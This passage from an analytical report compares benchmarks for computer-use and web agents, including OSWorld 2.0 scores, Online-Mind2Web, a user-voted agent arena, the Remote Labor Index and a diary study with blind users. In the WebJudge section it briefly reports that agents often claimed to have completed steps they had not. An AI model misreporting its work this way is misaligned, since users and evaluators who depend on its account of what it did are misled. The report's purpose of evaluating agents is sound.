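| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |
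| Claude Opus 5 | XLANG Lab, for OpenAI's table | August, offline subset | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August, offline subset | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The two Snorkel AI entries for Claude Opus 5 both use its maximum reasoning setting, and the leaderboard gives no reason for their 13-point difference in completion. The higher entry's exact score, 44.33%, is impossible for a single run of all 108 tasks but matches 43 successes out of 97. That run may have left out some tasks, so the lower entry is safer to use.

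Sai's result probably also explains the 73% that Cross reported in August. It is a partial score, and the agent completed only 28% of the tasks. The version 2.1 scores in the November launch tables aren't directly comparable with these either, so the published results aren't enough to rank the leading models reliably.

The Snorkel AI and Steel.dev leaderboards do not list Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces better computer use, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improved vision.

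The newer scores make several conclusions from June out of date. The best completion rate is now at least 31%, and probably higher, up from about 20%. OpenAI's models have risen above their earlier level of about 13%. MiniMax went from 4.6% with M3 to 26.9% with M3.1 Flash, above the best score in the original study. High completion no longer requires $72 per task, since Simular reports $15.70 for Sai. Unfinished attempts also get further, with an average partial score of 54% in the lower Claude Opus 5 entry, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8.

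It is unclear whether agents still fail on the longest tasks. The 17 longest make up only 16% of the benchmark, so an agent could complete 40% of all tasks without finishing any of those 17. The newer total scores also don't show whether agents still miss messages or guess. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the result and follows new requirements without dropping old ones. Those are the right improvements for this benchmark, but OpenAI supports the claim with examples rather than results on the relevant tasks.

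### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is another test of long professional tasks with results that a grader can verify. Despite its name, it is an interaction benchmark. The agent can use graphical programs, run commands, write code, search the web and call APIs. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam list graphical software as the main tool.

OSWorld 2.0 is designed around operating the interface, but GPT-5.5 often used code there, so in practice the benchmark may differ less from those built around other tools than its design suggests.

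The September launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for that model, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. The table omits the benchmark version. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than GPT-6 Astra, so its lower score probably reflects a change in the test or its scoring rather than a weaker model. The top three scores on version 1.1 are within a point, too close to rank the models.

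The scores suggest that long professional work remains difficult even when agents are allowed to use any tools. The total score doesn't separate graphical tasks from others, so it can't be used to measure how much of the difficulty comes from the interface.

### Interaction, length or professional knowledge

New messages, moving screens and questions to the user can explain only a small part of the low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0, because at most 22 of its 108 tasks involve any of them. An agent that failed all 22 could still complete 80% of the benchmark. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks with new messages (30%), compared with 13–14% of all tasks, but ten tasks are too few to show that such tasks are easier.

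Length matters, but not in the way that the simple formula for accumulating errors predicts. If an agent has a 24% chance of completing a half-hour task and its risk of failure per minute stays constant, its chance on a two-hour task is

0.24⁴ ≈ 0.3%

GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and 16.7% of those between 90 and 137 minutes. Many of the short tasks must therefore have been hard for reasons other than length, and some of the long ones suited the agent well.

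Specialist knowledge and precise vision are among those reasons. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a metal bracket from a drawing in the design program FreeCAD. The task used only that program, and nothing changed unless the agent changed it. The agent wrote a script, compared the bracket with a reference image and revised it over 202 steps, but got the diameter of the main cylinder wrong and scored 0.35. In another task, an agent had to black out every giant spider in a video from a computer game. It chose a suitable tool and preserved the video's length, but in one scene it covered the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left.

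Developers could test much of this without an interface, by asking a model to read the dimensions from the drawing or locate the spider in a still image. The expense claim is different because the agent also has to find the evidence. The employee number is in an old report, the account codes are in a guideline, and the agent has to infer that it needs both. Cross-source reasoning and implicit-state inference, which cover this kind of search, each appear in about 40% of the tasks.

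Researchers could separate these causes by changing the tasks. They could put all the necessary evidence in one folder and deliver every message at the start, which would remove most of the searching and all of the surprises. To measure the effect of length, they could start agents halfway through a task, with the first half done correctly. *InteractiveWorld* compared static and interactive versions of its tasks, but OSWorld 2.0 has no such comparison. If agents still failed most tasks even with all the evidence provided, better search and memory wouldn't be enough, and developers would have to improve the models' professional knowledge and precision.

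## Whether scores carry over to real websites and real work

Most of the scores so far come from environments that researchers built and can reset. A company choosing an agent wants to know how well it will do on real websites and real work. A benchmark score helps the company choose only if agents that score higher also do better outside the benchmark.

### Copies and live sites

Self-hosted sites such as WebArena's make tests repeatable, but the sites are few and never change. Developers also know the sites in advance, so they can train agents on them, deliberately or not.

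Live sites offer far more variety, but tasks on them stop working. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web about two years after its release, 47% were impossible or had outdated reference solutions. Many sites also block agents, so the scores cover only sites that allow them. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) excluded 107 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager and 20 of the 300 in Online-Mind2Web because the tasks were impossible or the sites blocked the researchers' network.

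Grading is harder too, since researchers can't read a real shop's database and the right answer may change over time. AssistantBench uses only questions whose answers stay the same. This excludes tasks that need current information and tasks that don't produce an answer, such as filling in a form.

Results also depend heavily on the site. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that OpenAI's browser agent Operator completed 68.6% of tasks on live sites, including 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026), three models succeeded in 89.3% of runs on a version of a website built for agents and 49.3% on an ordinary version of the same site. A benchmark that uses a tidier copy of a real site could therefore greatly overstate how well agents would do on the original.

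### Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, which uses 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy, so they built a simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. This agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They took most of the tasks from Mind2Web and its live successor, rewrote some and added 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection. The search agent solved only 22% of a sample of the 300 tasks, and 3% of the hardest third. In the main test, each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt.

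Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%, and none clearly beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. One of the four was from the company Browser Use, whose agent had been among those near 90% on WebVoyager. For that test, Browser Use had removed outdated tasks and reviewed doubtful verdicts by hand. The drop from 90% to 30% reflects harder tasks, the ban on searching and stricter marking together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

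Xue and colleagues also introduced an automatic judge, WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and uses the most relevant ones to decide whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's closing message, because agents often claimed to have done things they hadn't. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human ones on 85.7% of attempts, and its success rates differed from the human ones by 3.8 points on average. It underestimated the success rates of all six agents, including Claude Computer Use 3.7's by nine points. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human marking of all 300 attempts for $3,500, which helps explain why most developers use a model instead.

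These scores are now out of date. OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Steel.dev lists an agent from Browser Use at 97.0%. Steel.dev warns that the leaders used different judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Browser Use says it kept all 300 tasks, while many companies remove those they consider impossible before reporting a score. Another entry on Steel.dev's list, at 90.53%, can't be a simple share of 300 tasks, since 271 successes give 90.33% and 272 give 90.67%.

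Lenient judges and missing tasks could explain part of the rise from 61%, but probably not most of it, because two of the teams above 90% published their results for every task, so others can check them. Browser Use attributes its few remaining failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that have changed, and wants harder benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web is now saturated, a year and a half after it was used to show the weakness of its predecessor.

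A model can score higher on live websites than in a controlled environment if the live tasks are easier. GPT-5.4 did far better on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, than on the self-hosted WebArena-Verified, where it scored 67.3%. One likely reason is that three quarters of the Online-Mind2Web tasks take a person ten steps or fewer.

### Letting people set the tasks

Live websites make the environment realistic, but researchers still choose the tasks. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users choose them. A user picks a Windows or Linux desktop, adds files or opens websites if necessary, and writes an instruction. Two anonymous agents then attempt the task on identical virtual machines. The user watches both recordings, says which agent did better and marks each attempt as correct or incorrect.

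The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, unsuitable requests and votes on very weak agents. The votes came from 1,058 people and covered 12 agents. To turn them into a ranking, the researchers estimated an Elo score E for each agent, as in chess, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 has 1167 points and Operator has 1064, so Claude Sonnet 4 should win about 64% of comparisons between them. The table ranks the five agents that also had results on other benchmarks.

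| Agent | Elo score | Judged correct | Arena rank | OSWorld rank | WebVoyager rank | Online-Mind2Web rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The arena and OSWorld rank these five agents in the same order except for one neighbouring pair, although Wang and colleagues emphasise how much the rankings differ. The arena agrees less with the two web benchmarks, as one would expect if people ask for many things besides web browsing.

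Arena results differ most clearly from OSWorld scores for CoAct-1, an agent that can run code as well as click. It scored 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, but people judged 41.8% of its arena attempts correct, compared with 52.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The researchers found that CoAct-1 did well on technical tasks but often used code where clicking would have worked better, and its code sometimes failed in ways the recording didn't show. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so chance could explain some of its lower arena result. Still, this is the kind of failure to expect under the validity view when code helps more on the benchmark than on other people's tasks.

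Users' instructions were short, about 17 words on average, and often vague. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. When both agents were correct, people didn't consistently prefer the faster one. They sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request and tried to correct itself, so an Elo score reflects more than whether the agent completed the task.

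The arena is closer to ordinary use than OSWorld is, but it still differs from deployment. Most of the participants were paid, and they worked on borrowed desktops, where a failed task had no consequences for them. Wang and colleagues present the arena as a complement to benchmarks rather than a replacement. Its agents date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

### The Remote Labor Index

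For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that someone had already paid for, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

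The agent receives the brief and the files. People compare its result with the professional's and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

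Better harnesses probably contributed to this rise. For Claude Fable 5's run, the Center for AI Safety supplied a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than twice the 17.9% of the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests a large improvement in the model itself.

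The index measures outcomes rather than interface skill, because Mazeika and colleagues don't prescribe an environment or type of agent and the judges see only the finished files. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Judges have to open the model to notice this, which is one reason an automatic judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while people passed 6.3%.

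The projects aren't a random sample of remote work either. The researchers excluded work that required contact with people or that they couldn't easily evaluate on their platform. An agent that does well on the index may still be poor at finding out what a client wants.

Anthropic's launch table allows a rough comparison between success on these projects and scores on other tests. FrontierCode is a coding benchmark. The OSWorld 2.1 scores are partial scores on its offline set.

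| Model | Remote Labor Index | OSWorld 2.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 89.3% | 49.1% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 87.2% | 45.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 79.5% | 42.8% | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 83.5% | 32.4% | 65.6% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest on all four tests. Only FrontierCode also ranks the other three models in the same order as the Remote Labor Index, but their index scores are too close for the order to mean much. Four models are too few to show which test is the best predictor, and there is no evidence here that the interface benchmark predicts paid work better than the exam does. The size of a model's lead on a test is an even weaker guide to its lead on the index. Claude Fable 5.2 is 2.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on OSWorld 2.1, but it completes almost twice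 as many projects on the index.

### Agents in daily use

Studies that relate benchmark scores to success in deployment are very rare. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, though this diary study was meant to find out how well agents help blind people use a computer. For three weeks, eight blind participants had a GPT-5 agent on their own computers that worked with their screen readers. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, mostly for office work.

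GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34%. On the partly completed ones, it got through about two thirds of the necessary steps before failing. One participant wanted custom margins in Word, and the agent wrongly reported that there was no such option. That mistake is especially harmful for someone who can't see the screen to check. The agents did best when a command matched a visible control, such as changing a font, and worse when they had to find hidden settings or keep track of several requirements.

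The researchers then ran the same commands with four other models. Claude Sonnet completed 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS 39.8% and Qwen3-VL 37.9%. The order was different in the arena, where people judged 34.3% of GPT-5's attempts correct and 49.9% of UI-TARS-1.5's. Agents in the diary study received a structured description of the screen as well as screenshots, while those in the arena received only screenshots. That may have helped GPT-5 more than UI-TARS, which its developers built to work from images. Scores on two tests that use real users' requests can therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from benchmark scores.

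GPT-5's 52.5% is close to the 57.6% that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured on OSWorld, but the tasks and harnesses differed, so one close match is weak evidence that OSWorld predicts everyday success. The diary figure also covers only what people chose to delegate. Some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures, which can raise the success rate even if the model doesn't improve.

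A study of whether benchmark scores predict performance on real work would need perhaps 20 models of varying ability, each scored on exam, coding and interface benchmarks under the same conditions. For several months, a few companies would assign their employees' real requests to these models at random, because people would otherwise give the hardest work to the best models. The employees, without knowing which model they had, would record whether they could use the result without redoing it, how long they spent correcting it and whether the agent caused any harm. They would also note the tasks they decided not to delegate.

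The researchers could then fit

success = a + b × general score + c × interface score

where the general score comes from the exam and coding tests. A value of c clearly above zero would support the neglect view, while a c near zero and a large b would support the carry-over view. With 500 requests per model, each success rate near 50% would have a margin of about 4.4 points, small enough to separate most of the models. The main obstacle is that companies would have to let weak agents handle real work.

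### What a controlled test can diagnose

A benchmark can help researchers find a model's weaknesses even if its scores don't predict how well the model would do a job. Controlled environments are good for this because researchers can isolate one skill, repeat the test exactly and see whether a fix worked.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues built MiniWeb, a benchmark of 369 tasks on 65 artificial but connected websites. It separately grades each interaction in a task, such as setting a price filter or uploading a file. All ten open-weight agents they tested were worst at dragging. They succeeded at it in 12.4% of cases, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills. In 72% of the dragging failures, the agent found the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during or just after the drag.

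An overall success rate on most web benchmarks would hardly show this. When the researchers labelled the skills required by 15,700 tasks from four such benchmarks, including WebArena, only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. MiniWeb itself has just 17 dragging cases, so the 12.4% is a rough figure, but developers can use it to decide what to work on.

In the same study, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on single interactions from the artificial sites. Its success rate on single interactions rose from 55.3% to 80.3% on artificial sites it hadn't seen, but its success rate on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web fell from 17.9% to 8.6%, because it had learned to stop after one interaction. With a planner that split each task into single interactions, the trained model completed 33.9% of the live tasks, compared with 21.8% for the untrained model with the same planner. The training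 had taught skills that worked on real websites, but nobody could have told from the score on artificial sites alone that the model would need a planner to use them.
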